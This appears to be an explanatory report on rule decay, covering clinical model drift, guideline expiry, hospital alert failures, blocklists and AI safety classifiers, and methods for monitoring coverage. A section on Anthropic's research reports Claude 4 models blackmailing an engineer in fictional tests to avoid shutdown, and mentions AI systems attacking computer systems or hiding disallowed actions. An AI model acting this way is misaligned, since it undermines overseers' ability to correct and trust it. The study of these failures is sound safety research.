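Xu, Liu and Li (2025), in *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model*, tested two ways to limit drift in a model that predicts kidney injury in general hospital patients. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review from October 2026, describes a 20-variable model that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and better after researchers refitted it to local patients. The review concludes that simplicity and local recalibration matter more than complexity when a model moves to a new hospital.

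Another model in the review kept a c-statistic above 0.80 when researchers tested it on later patients and in other places. This is good evidence that it still ranked patients well by risk, but the Veterans Affairs models also kept their ability to rank patients while their predictions drifted. An earlier review found that studies of machine-learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration, so drift in these models could go unnoticed even when researchers retest them.

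Some drift makes little practical difference. When researchers followed hospital models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium over several years, they saw signs of a calibration shift for sepsis and delirium, but the models remained just as useful for clinical decisions. If a doctor acts on any risk above 10%, drift that moves a patient's score from 30% to 40% doesn't change the decision, but drift from 8% to 12% does.

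The kidney study therefore advises hospitals to update a model when its performance changes quickly, instead of relying only on annual or biannual updates. Van Calster and colleagues argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, and that a successful test shows only that the model worked in one place at one time. They recommend testing a model locally before use and monitoring it afterwards.

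### How long guidelines stay valid

Clinical guidelines are lists of recommendations for doctors on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. A recommendation can go out of date when new research changes the evidence behind it, but it can't drift out of calibration, because it doesn't predict a number.

Shekelle and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how quickly guidelines go out of date in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001). They examined 17 guidelines that the agency, part of the US government, still had in circulation. They set criteria for when a guideline needed an update, surveyed 170 members of the panels that had written the guidelines, 71% of whom replied, and searched for new evidence. According to the agency's account, AHRQ (2002), the search covered newer guidelines, editorials and reviews, so it relied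 partly on other experts having already noticed important trials.

AHRQ concluded that almost half of the guidelines should be withdrawn and that six needed additional information. Only three were valid enough to stay in circulation unchanged.

The team used survival analysis, a method medical researchers often use to study how long patients live, to estimate how long guidelines stay valid. It estimates the share still valid at each point in time, and it can include guidelines that are still valid when the study ends. By this estimate, 90% were still valid after 3.6 years, and half were out of date after 5.8 years. Shekelle and colleagues proposed a review every three years.

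Researchers in a later Spanish study sampled 113 individual recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They reran each guideline's literature search to cover the roughly four years since the original, and found 39,136 references. Two clinical experts and a specialist in guideline methods then judged whether each relevant reference was "key", meaning it could trigger an update. A recommendation counted as out of date from the publication of its first key reference.

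| Years since the original search | Recommendations still valid | Share of the remaining valid ones that expired that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 4.3% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, suggests that recommendations expired more slowly as they got older. But only 25 of the 113 expired, so the slowdown could be due to chance.

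This study measured time from the literature search, which happens before a guideline is published. Three of the four searches began in 2007, for guidelines published in 2008 or 2009. Some recommendations may therefore have been out of date when doctors first read them.

The researchers warned that waiting more than three years to review a guideline could be too long, and suggested checking for new evidence every 6 to 12 months. Recommendations on heavily researched questions were more likely to need an update. The medical topic and the strength of the recommendation made no clear difference.

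### What counts as out of date

The American and Spanish results seem to conflict. In the American results, 90% of whole guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but in the Spanish results, only 81% of single recommendations were still valid after three. A guideline contains many recommendations, so it should become partly outdated sooner than any one of them. If a guideline had ten recommendations that expired independently at the Spanish rate, the chance that all ten were still valid after three years would be 13%. The four Spanish guidelines averaged 62 recommendations each.

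The findings probably differ because the two teams set different standards. A guideline can remain useful overall when a few of its recommendations need revision, whereas a single key reference was enough for a recommendation to fail the Spanish test.

That test was also lenient about what justified an update. Of the 69 key references, 46 changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, which may not change the advice. Only one recommendation, about drugs for depression, had references that changed its direction. The 22% of recommendations counted as out of date after four years were therefore mostly ones that needed review, and the share that gave doctors wrong advice was probably much lower.

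The clinical experts and the methods specialist agreed poorly on which references were key, with kappa values between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team settled disagreements by discussion, but another team might have reached a different total. The study could also have missed some outdated advice because it searched only for randomised trials and systematic reviews, and not, for example, for safety warnings based on reports of side effects.

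### Continuously updated guidelines

A *living guideline* is one whose developers repeat the literature search at short intervals and revise individual recommendations when important evidence appears, without waiting to rewrite the whole document. The World Health Organization used this approach for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care.

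This approach suits the Spanish results, in which most recommendations lasted at least four years but a minority went out of date sooner. Rewriting all of them every year would waste effort, and always waiting five years to review them would leave the outdated ones in use.

Finding the few recommendations that are out of date takes a lot of work. The Spanish team needed 43 people and about 1,171 hours to check its four guidelines. It spent almost half of that time on the first sorting of references, only 2.4% of which were relevant. The team suggested narrower searches and a database that links each recommendation to its evidence, so that software could do part of the sorting.

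Updating a guideline doesn't update the hospital software based on it, so an alert will keep showing the old advice until someone edits its rule.

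## Word filters, classifiers and written principles in AI assistants

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, can also keep following an old rule after its developer has adopted a new one. How long this lasts depends on where the rule is stored. A word list is separate from the language model that writes the answers, so a developer can edit it in minutes. A rule that the model learned in training stays the same until the developer retrains it.

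### Word lists for answers and for training data

A developer can place a word filter between the user and the model. With Microsoft's blocklist service, for example, the developer can correct a miss or a false positive within minutes.

Developers have also used word lists to filter training text, where mistakes last much longer. A well-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages from April 2019. Its makers removed every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Developers used C4 to train models such as T5 and the Switch Transformer, which were among the largest English language models of their time.

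*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what the word list had removed by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except that list.

| | Without the word list | With the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Words and punctuation marks | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the other pages. One likely reason is that a single match was enough to remove a page. If each word independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing a listed word, and a 10,000-word page has a 63% chance. SpamAssassin's points system reduces this problem because one match is rarely enough to mark a message as spam.

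The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some of those pages may still have contained hateful or obscene language, so the remaining 69% were not necessarily all false positives.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be filtered out than pages that mentioned other identities. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

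The list also removed 42% of the pages that a language model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. These classifications are uncertain because the model was trained on tweets. It could well have treated some listed words as signs of African American English, since the list includes slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. If so, the measured gap is too large.

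The list was an odd choice for filtering C4, because it was made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false positive in autocomplete does little harm, since someone who wants to search for a listed word can still type it in full. In C4, a false positive removed a whole page from the training data. Dodge and colleagues warn that models trained on such data will work poorly on text by and about the groups whose pages are missing, and they recommend against using blocklists to filter web text.

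Deleting a word from the list would not change a model already trained on C4. A developer would have to filter the web pages again, which cost thousands of dollars for C4, and then train a new model, which costs far more.

Some later collections filtered web pages by their addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first filter that combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a severity-weighted score for words in the address. It ignores the page's text, so a medical article on an ordinary website passes even if it contains several words from the C4 list. But a list of addresses goes out of date as new sites appear. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million addresses of adult sites, which its maintainer updates two or three times a week. A school using this list to control internet access can download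 each update, but a collection of training text keeps the results of whichever version its makers used.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

Many AI services also use a classifier to check users' requests and the assistant's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company builds traditional classifiers, such as the one in its Moderation API, which other developers can use. Staff write a policy and use it to label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe. The classifier learns from these labeled examples and never receives the policy itself.

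Changing a policy does not change a classifier already trained on examples labeled under the old version. Suppose a company has treated all instructions for picking locks as unsafe and decides to allow them for people locked out of their own homes. Staff must find the old examples about locks, relabel those that the new policy allows, probably write more, and retrain the classifier. Until they finish, the classifier will keep applying the old policy.

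If a classifier can't identify a new word's meaning from the rest of the sentence, staff need labelled examples that contain the word, and there may be very few if it appeared last week.

### Classifiers that read a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that receive a written policy along with each text they classify. A game forum might supply a policy that bans offers of cheating software but allows complaints about cheats. For each post, the model returns a decision and its reasoning. If the forum later wants to ban complaints that name individual players, a moderator can add a sentence to the policy, and the model will apply the new version to the next post.

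| What changes | Word list | Classifier with fixed categories | Classifier that reads a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People coin a word for something the rule already bans | Add the word | Retrain with new examples if it misses the word | Explain the word in the policy if it misses it |
| A banned word gains a harmless meaning | Delete the word or accept false positives | Retrain with examples of both meanings | Explain both meanings in the policy |
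| The developer allows something it used to ban | Delete every word that now blocks it | Relabel old examples and retrain | Edit the policy |

This kind of classifier still depends on what the underlying model learned in training. It may miss a new word that appears in neither the training data nor the policy. A policy that explains dozens of slang terms also becomes a lexicon that someone has to keep current.

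OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. The first gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The other two measured F1 scores on public collections of labelled text. OpenAI made the larger safeguard model from gpt-oss-120b, a general model, and Safety Reasoner is its internal counterpart to the safeguard models.

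| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The percentages in the first test understate how accurately the models applied each policy. If a model applied five policies to each text and made independent mistakes, it would need to be right about 86% of the time on each policy to get all five right 46% of the time.

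The tests can't show how well the models keep up with new language, because all the texts came from fixed collections. OpenAI's 2022 data was also slightly out of date. The company tested the models with its internal policies and had to adapt one policy because it had changed since staff labelled the data.

OpenAI gives two reasons to keep some older classifiers. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads a written policy, and reading the policy for every text takes much more time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power.

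To save computing power in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier to find relevant content and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Coverage therefore still depends partly on a trained classifier, which can miss new language. Suppose the small classifier passes on 95% of harmful messages and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, for a total coverage of 85.5%. If new slang lowers the first figure to 60%, total coverage drops to 54%. A new policy could raise it to at most 60%, because Safety Reasoner never receives the other messages. To catch those, OpenAI would have to retrain the small classifier or send more messages to Safety Reasoner.

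### A hundred expressions used by young people

A model's knowledge of slang depends partly on how old the slang is. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested four language models, 24 young people (aged 11 to 14), 18 parents and 12 professional moderators on 100 expressions from games, social media and video platforms. Mehta, who was at a middle school in California, belongs to the generation they studied.

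For each expression, the researchers tested whether people and models knew its basic meaning, how the meaning varied between platforms, and how someone could use it to cause harm. For example, someone might say "let him cook" to encourage a skilled player or to mock a bad one.

| Group or model | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
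| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults, and most did better on context. The differences in the last column are too small to rank them reliably. With 100 expressions, a score near 40% has a typical random error of about five percentage points, so Claude's four-point lead over the moderators could easily be due to chance.

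The gap between the young people and everyone else is much larger, but the method probably exaggerates it. The researchers judged the models' answers against interpretations that young people had validated, which favored the young participants. The young people also answered in their own words, with platform screenshots to help, while the adults filled in an online questionnaire.

The prompts contained each expression without a surrounding conversation, along with a direct request for possible safety concerns. The last column therefore measures whether a model can recognize that a phrase can be harmful. This is easier than moderation because the prompt hints at harm, but harder because a moderator can read the messages before and after the phrase. The study did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag a friendly "let him cook".

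Parents understood 68% of all the expressions but only 31% of the quickly changing ones that were less than three months old. When an abbreviation's meaning had shifted, moderators identified the current use 28% of the time and the AI systems 32%. One example is "kys", which people now use to tell someone to harm themselves. Mehta and Giunchiglia don't report how the AI systems did on the newest expressions alone.

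All four models are now old, and newer ones have had more time to learn these 100 expressions, so a fair repeat of the test would need newer slang.

### Anthropic's argument for judgement

A developer can also train the assistant itself to decide what to refuse. Anthropic trains Claude using a *constitution*, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. The version it published in January 2026 devotes much more space to explanations than the previous one, which The Decoder, a technology news site, describes as basically a list of individual principles.

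Anthropic argues that a model will meet situations nobody anticipated, where specific rules can produce bad results, especially if followed rigidly. A model that understands a rule's purpose is more likely to act sensibly. In its constitution, Anthropic compares this with the trust people place in experienced professionals, who use their judgement instead of "following rigid checklists".

The argument for principles over word rules applies to changes in language as well as to unusual cases. A rule against answering questions that contain "unalive" depends on how people use that word. A principle such as "support people who may be thinking of suicide and don't help them harm themselves" still applies when they use another word. But the model must understand the new word, and Mehta and Giunchiglia's results suggest that it may not.

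Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. One, according to Fortune (2026), forbids giving meaningful help with a biological weapons attack. Anthropic says firm rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, and it uses them where the stakes are especially high. In such cases, preventing a catastrophe matters more than avoiding an occasional wrong refusal.

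Firm rules also make violations easier to recognise. If a model with an absolute rule against deceiving its operators deceives them, staff can agree that something went wrong. A model that may weigh honesty against other values can offer a plausible reason for the deception, and some staff may accept it.

A hard constraint is still very different from a word list. The model has to use what it learned in training to decide whether an answer about growing bacteria gives "meaningful" help with a weapon, so no one can verify the constraint by reading a list of terms.

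Claude's constitution is public, but outsiders can't tell from the text alone how well a model follows its principles. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the transparency but objects that the document gives little information about its role in training.

### Training with reasons and training on similar cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough while people mainly used Claude for conversation, but in these tests the model acted as an agent, able to use tools such as email on its own.

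The researchers think this gap in the training was the main cause. If they are right, it resembles the drift in the hospital cases. Developers had begun to use the models for a kind of work that the safety training barely covered, though the training itself hadn't become worse.

The team first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, with the AI behaving well in every example. It then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and finally examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

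| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence for teaching reasons, because both sets used the same kind of dilemma and showed only good behaviour. The advice examples were much less like the test, yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger. Their quality also mattered. Claude finished writing them by revising each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the team left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

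Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the misbehaviour rate there but did not improve results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had used the newer methods. Similarly, a blocklist that holds every known spelling of a word may still miss the next one. Training on similar dilemmas also makes the test less useful as a warning, because a good result is then weaker evidence of good behaviour in other situations.

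The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Another experiment added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the dilemmas.

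These experiments don't directly compare principles with fixed rules. To do that, researchers would have to train one model on a list of prohibitions and another on the reasons for them, then test both in situations that neither training set covered. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that a score of zero in their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

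OpenAI got a less encouraging result with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers compared a model trained on documents about AIs that behave well with one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two scored similarly in realistic tests of chats and agents. OpenAI used a different model and documents from an earlier study, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it does show that training on documents about good behaviour isn't always enough.

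Anthropic's researchers have since described the problem as unsolved. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Written principles may apply to situations nobody listed, but developers still have to test whether the model applies them there.

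### When a word list works better

A word list has advantages over training when a developer knows exactly which words to block and needs to act quickly. Suppose a court forbids a company to reveal the name of a crime victim. The company can add the name to its assistant's blocklist and, within minutes, send a test message to confirm that the filter blocks it. Training the model not to reveal the name would take much longer, and the company couldn't be sure that the training had worked in every context.

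A word list is also easier to audit, because an auditor can trace each blocked answer to an exact entry. A classifier that reads a policy explains its decisions in writing, but OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content and may not reflect the policy it was given. The explanation may help a moderator find a mistake, but it is weaker evidence of why an answer was blocked than a matched word is.

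If the victim has the same name as a well-known athlete, the filter could still block answers about the athlete by mistake. The company would have to either accept these errors or add the victim's town to the pattern and risk missing answers that mention only the name. It would also have to remember to delete the entry if the court lifted the order.

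## How to detect decay before it causes a miss

The easiest sign of decay to watch is a rule's firing rate, because most systems already record every match. But a rule can keep the same firing rate while its coverage collapses. The number of harmful messages it catches depends on three things:

hits = messages × share harmful × coverage

Suppose a platform handles a million messages a month, and its blocklist loses a third of its coverage between March and September.

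| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share harmful | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Hits | 900 | 900 |
| Misses | 100 | 600 |

A moderator who looks only at the hits sees no change, although the list now misses six times as many harmful messages. Harmful messages could easily increase as coverage falls, since people who have found a way past a filter have a reason to send more. Hits can also fall while the list works as well as before. If people send half as many harmful messages and coverage stays at 90%, hits drop to 450.

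The formula also leaves out false positives, which a raw firing rate includes. A list that loses 100 harmful matches and gains 100 harmless ones fires as often as before. To tell these cases apart, a maintainer needs other evidence about what the rule catches and misses.

### Control charts

Firing rates are still useful for finding abrupt failures. A *control chart* plots a count over time, with a line for its average and limits usually set three standard deviations above and below. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) used control charts to study 226 alerts over about five years at a 576-bed hospital in Portland, Oregon. The data covered 8,300 alert-months, where one alert-month is one alert in use for one month.

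One of the researchers looked at a graph of each alert and picked out 21 odd patterns. The team traced four to faults and eight to expected changes, and couldn't explain the other nine. Neither users nor technical staff had noticed any of the faults.

| Alert | Change in firing | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use the standard order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | From 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 | Pharmacy staff replaced the placeholder entry that triggered the alert with the real drug |
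| Give the flu vaccine before discharge | None in two flu seasons | Nobody turned the alert on |
| Record the height of blood-cancer patients | Dropped to zero | The hospital discontinued the department entry that the alert used |
| Prescribe anti-clotting drugs for heart disease | At least doubled from about 200 a month | Someone edited the rule |

The edit to the heart-disease alert added more drugs that would switch it off, so it should have fired less often. Instead it fired more often, and nobody could explain why.

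The team then tested whether control charts would have picked out the same alerts automatically. Kassakian (2016), in *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*, lists four patterns that counted as a warning:

- one point more than three standard deviations from the average
- two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the average
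- six or more points that steadily rise or fall

Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a stable enough history to chart. The flu alert didn't, because it fires only in season. The charts covered 19 of the 21 odd patterns and flagged 18 of them, along with 44 other alerts. Kassakian and colleagues therefore report a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 29%.

These figures measure how well the charts agreed with one expert's visual judgment, not how well they found faults. The charts flagged all three confirmed faults they could be used on. But staff who followed up every warning would have investigated 62 alerts, and nobody checked whether any of the extra 44 were faulty. Chance alone produces many such warnings. Over five years of monthly counts, a perfectly stable alert has about a one-in-five chance of spending eight consecutive months on the same side of its average.

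Faster detection would make the causes easier to find. The nine unexplained patterns were hard to investigate partly because some were several years old and the record system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules.

*Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, by Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, describes a method that can raise a warning within days. It removes the weekly cycle from an alert's daily counts, then calculates how much better a change in the average explains the last 14 days than a constant average does. The researchers tested it on real counts from four alerts, which they altered by known amounts. This table gives the detection delay in days, averaged over every possible false-alarm rate. That average includes settings that raise constant false alarms, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

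| Drop in daily alerts | New method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 0.57 | 2.36 |
| By a third | 1.11 | 2.16 |
| By a sixth | 1.89 | 2.19 |

The method detected large drops quickly but was barely better than guessing when the alert fired a sixth less often. A slow decline is even harder to detect. In the earlier model of the amiodarone alert, for example, the firing rate falls by only about 2% in two weeks.

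Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six statistical methods on alerts with known faults. Five detected the faults in a lead-test alert and a vaccine alert, but the researchers credit only the sixth with detecting the fault in the amiodarone alert. A hospital that relied on a single method could therefore miss a whole type of failure. Comparing each month's firings with those from the same month a year earlier would also help, since the alert in the model loses 40% of its firings in its second year.

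A real change in the firing rate doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an isolation alert at the Mayo Clinic whose firing rate changed sharply even though its logic had no error. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of eligible patients would remove some of the ambiguity. Kassakian and colleagues instead assumed that patient numbers varied by less than 20%, because counting the eligible patients for every alert would have taken too much work.

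### Test cases with known answers

A *probe* is a test case with a known right answer, run on the live system to check that a rule still works. For a blocklist, it could be a message that contains a listed word. For the amiodarone alert, it could be a fictional patient who has taken the drug for more than a year without a thyroid test. Probes are especially useful for rules that rarely fire. A control chart is no use for a rule that fires twice a year, but a daily probe can reveal a complete failure within a day.

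*Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes automated tests at a medical centre in Dallas. Before staff build an alert, they write down its required behaviour in tables, such as which departments should see it and how long it should stay off after a nurse responds. A program then compares the tables with the settings in the record system. For an alert about stroke patients who may have trouble swallowing tablets, one test found that the alert was set to stay off for 2 hours instead of the required 24. The centre keeps the tests after an alert goes live, and a failed test opens a ticket for investigation. The full set of tests made 6,126 checks in 165 seconds.

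Most of these tests check a rule's settings, not whether it fires for a patient. They could have caught the accidental edit to Boston's lead alert but would have missed the amiodarone fault, because that rule still listed code 40, as originally specified.

A test patient could have exposed the amiodarone fault, but only if the tester had selected the drug again after its code changed. The alert would have kept firing for a test patient entered in 2008, whose record still held the old code. Testers therefore need to re-enter their test patients regularly, the same way staff enter real ones.

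Probes also cover only the situations people think to test. The Dallas team ran the stroke alert on real patients before nurses could see it, and found that it fired too rarely. The rule checked for scheduled doses of oral drugs, but the emergency department often ordered them "as needed". The team corrected the rule and added the missing situation to its tests.

Testers can also invent words to see how much a list depends on existing ones. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) altered tweets about opioids to simulate new slang. The coverage of a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration fell from 95% to 10%, and the list still matched that 10% only because those tweets contained other listed terms. Language models also missed more of the altered tweets. Removing a list's words will almost always make it fail, so this experiment shows how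 much coverage the list could lose to new slang, but not how quickly.

### Reviewing what the rule let through

A reviewer who reads a random sample of unmatched messages can find new words that nobody thought to test, provided that the reviewer understands them. The sample has to be large because misses are rare. If a share *m* of the unmatched messages are misses, the probability that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−*mn*). For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, this has to be 0.05, which gives:

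*n* ≈ 3 / *m*

In September, about 0.06% of the unmatched messages were misses, so the reviewer would need to read about 5,000 of them. In March, when the rate was 0.01%, the reviewer would have needed to read about 30,000.

A single miss doesn't show that a list has decayed, because even a good list misses some messages. The reviewer has to estimate the total. If the list caught 900 messages in a month of one million, three misses in a sample of 5,000 would suggest about 600 misses in the whole month, and therefore coverage of 900 / (900 + 600), or 60%. But the 95% confidence interval for coverage would run from about 34% to 88%, because the estimate rests on only three misses. Even a sample of 5,000 with no misses would only just rule out coverage as low as 60%. To estimate the number of misses with a typical random error of 20%, the reviewer would need to find about 25, which at this rate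 would take a sample of about 42,000 messages.

A classifier can reduce the work by ranking the unmatched messages. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, about half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. If the same were true of the 600 misses, about 300 would be among the 32,000 highest-scoring messages, and a sample of 320 from that group would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the classifier may give low scores to messages with new code words, so part of the sample should still come from the lower-scoring messages.

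Hospital staff can use much smaller samples if they start with patients who should trigger an alert. If the alert misses 40% of them, a sample of six records has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Staff have to find these patients without using the alert's own codes, for example by searching pharmacy records for the name of the drug. Otherwise they will miss the same patients the alert does.

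Reviewing a sample of the rule's matches can reveal false positives, such as a listed word that has gained a harmless meaning. This usually takes less reading than searching unmatched text for misses. If 10% of the matches are harmless, a sample of about 30 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Comparing the list with user reports

A second source of harmful messages can provide a more precise estimate. Suppose a list catches 900 harmful messages in a month, users report 200, and 120 of the messages are in both groups. The list caught 120 of the 200 reported messages, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all harmful messages, the total is:

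900 × 200 / 120 = 1,500

Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. With 200 reports, the coverage estimate has a typical random error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The estimate is too optimistic if the list and the users tend to catch the same easy cases. Suppose there are really 3,000 harmful messages, some openly abusive and others in coded language.

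| | Openly abusive | In code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| The list catches | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Users report | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| In both groups | 119 | 1 | 120 |

The totals for the list, the reports and the overlap haven't changed, so the calculation still gives 1,500 harmful messages and 60% coverage, but the true coverage is 30%. Most of the reported messages are openly abusive, which makes them a poor sample of what the list misses.

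Calculating the totals separately for the two kinds of message would give the right answers here, because 840 × 170 / 119 is 1,200 and 60 × 30 / 1 is 1,800. In practice, an estimate based on a single overlapping message would be almost useless. A maintainer would also have to know in advance which messages were in code.

The opposite error occurs if the list hides messages before anyone can read them. Users can't report messages they never saw, so the overlap shrinks and the list's coverage seems much too low. The calculation therefore works better for a list that only flags messages, or with a second source, such as a classifier, that checks messages before the list hides them.

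Even a biased estimate of coverage can help detect decay if its bias stays about the same. For example, if the list caught 75% of reported messages in spring but only 60% in autumn, and users' reporting habits haven't changed, its coverage has probably decayed.

### Searching recent text for new words

Software can also search for new words before users report them, often by comparing recent text with an old dictionary. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (Rossini and van der Plas, 2026) used this method to search 527 million Reddit posts for words that had appeared since 2015.

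Researchers looking for new words started with 124.6 million distinct strings and removed any that appeared in a collection of 16.3 million word forms from before 2015. They then filtered out likely typing errors, foreign words, and anything that appeared fewer than 100 times, and had several language models vote on the rest. This left 1,021 candidates, few enough for people to check by hand, and 599 of them (59%) were genuine new words or names.

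That percentage doesn't show how many new words the filters removed by mistake. The method also can't detect a new meaning of an old word, so it would miss "gammon" as an insult. It would miss "le$bean" too, because it accepts only strings made entirely of letters. The minimum of 100 uses delays detection, since a code word that appears twice a week in the collection would take almost a year to qualify. A maintainer would still have to decide which new words signalled harmful content.

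Another approach starts with words already on the list and looks for others that people use in similar ways. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested this on dog whistles, which are phrases that seem innocent to most people but send a hidden message to others. For example, some writers use "dual citizens" to question the loyalty of Jewish people. The team gave each method a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how many of the others it found. These are the best results for Word2Vec, an older program that compares words by the contexts in which they appear:

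| Collection | Proposed terms that were correct | Hidden dog whistles found |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 Reddit posts, all with a dog whistle | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| About 300,000 posts from Gab, a far-right alternative to Twitter | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 7 million tweets | 3.0% | 1.5% |

On the tweets, a maintainer would have had to reject 97 of every 100 suggestions, and the program would still have missed almost all of the dog whistles. A similar method did much better in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, where people rejected only 36% of the proposed words. Open insults are probably easier to find than phrases that also have an innocent meaning.

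Sasse and colleagues also built their own system, EarShot. It looks for posts similar in meaning to those that contain known dog whistles, then extracts possible coded terms from them, in one version by asking a language model. This raised the F-score by 2 to 20 percentage points. The language models were small and from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

The test can't show how well any of these systems would find a new dog whistle, because the correct answers came from lists people had already made. A system that found an unlisted one would lose points for it. The language models may also have learned some of the listed terms in training.

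*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) points out that such methods usually need known starting terms and search only a predefined subject or collection. They can therefore miss a code word that develops elsewhere. People may also replace a code word once others recognise it, so a maintainer has to repeat the search.

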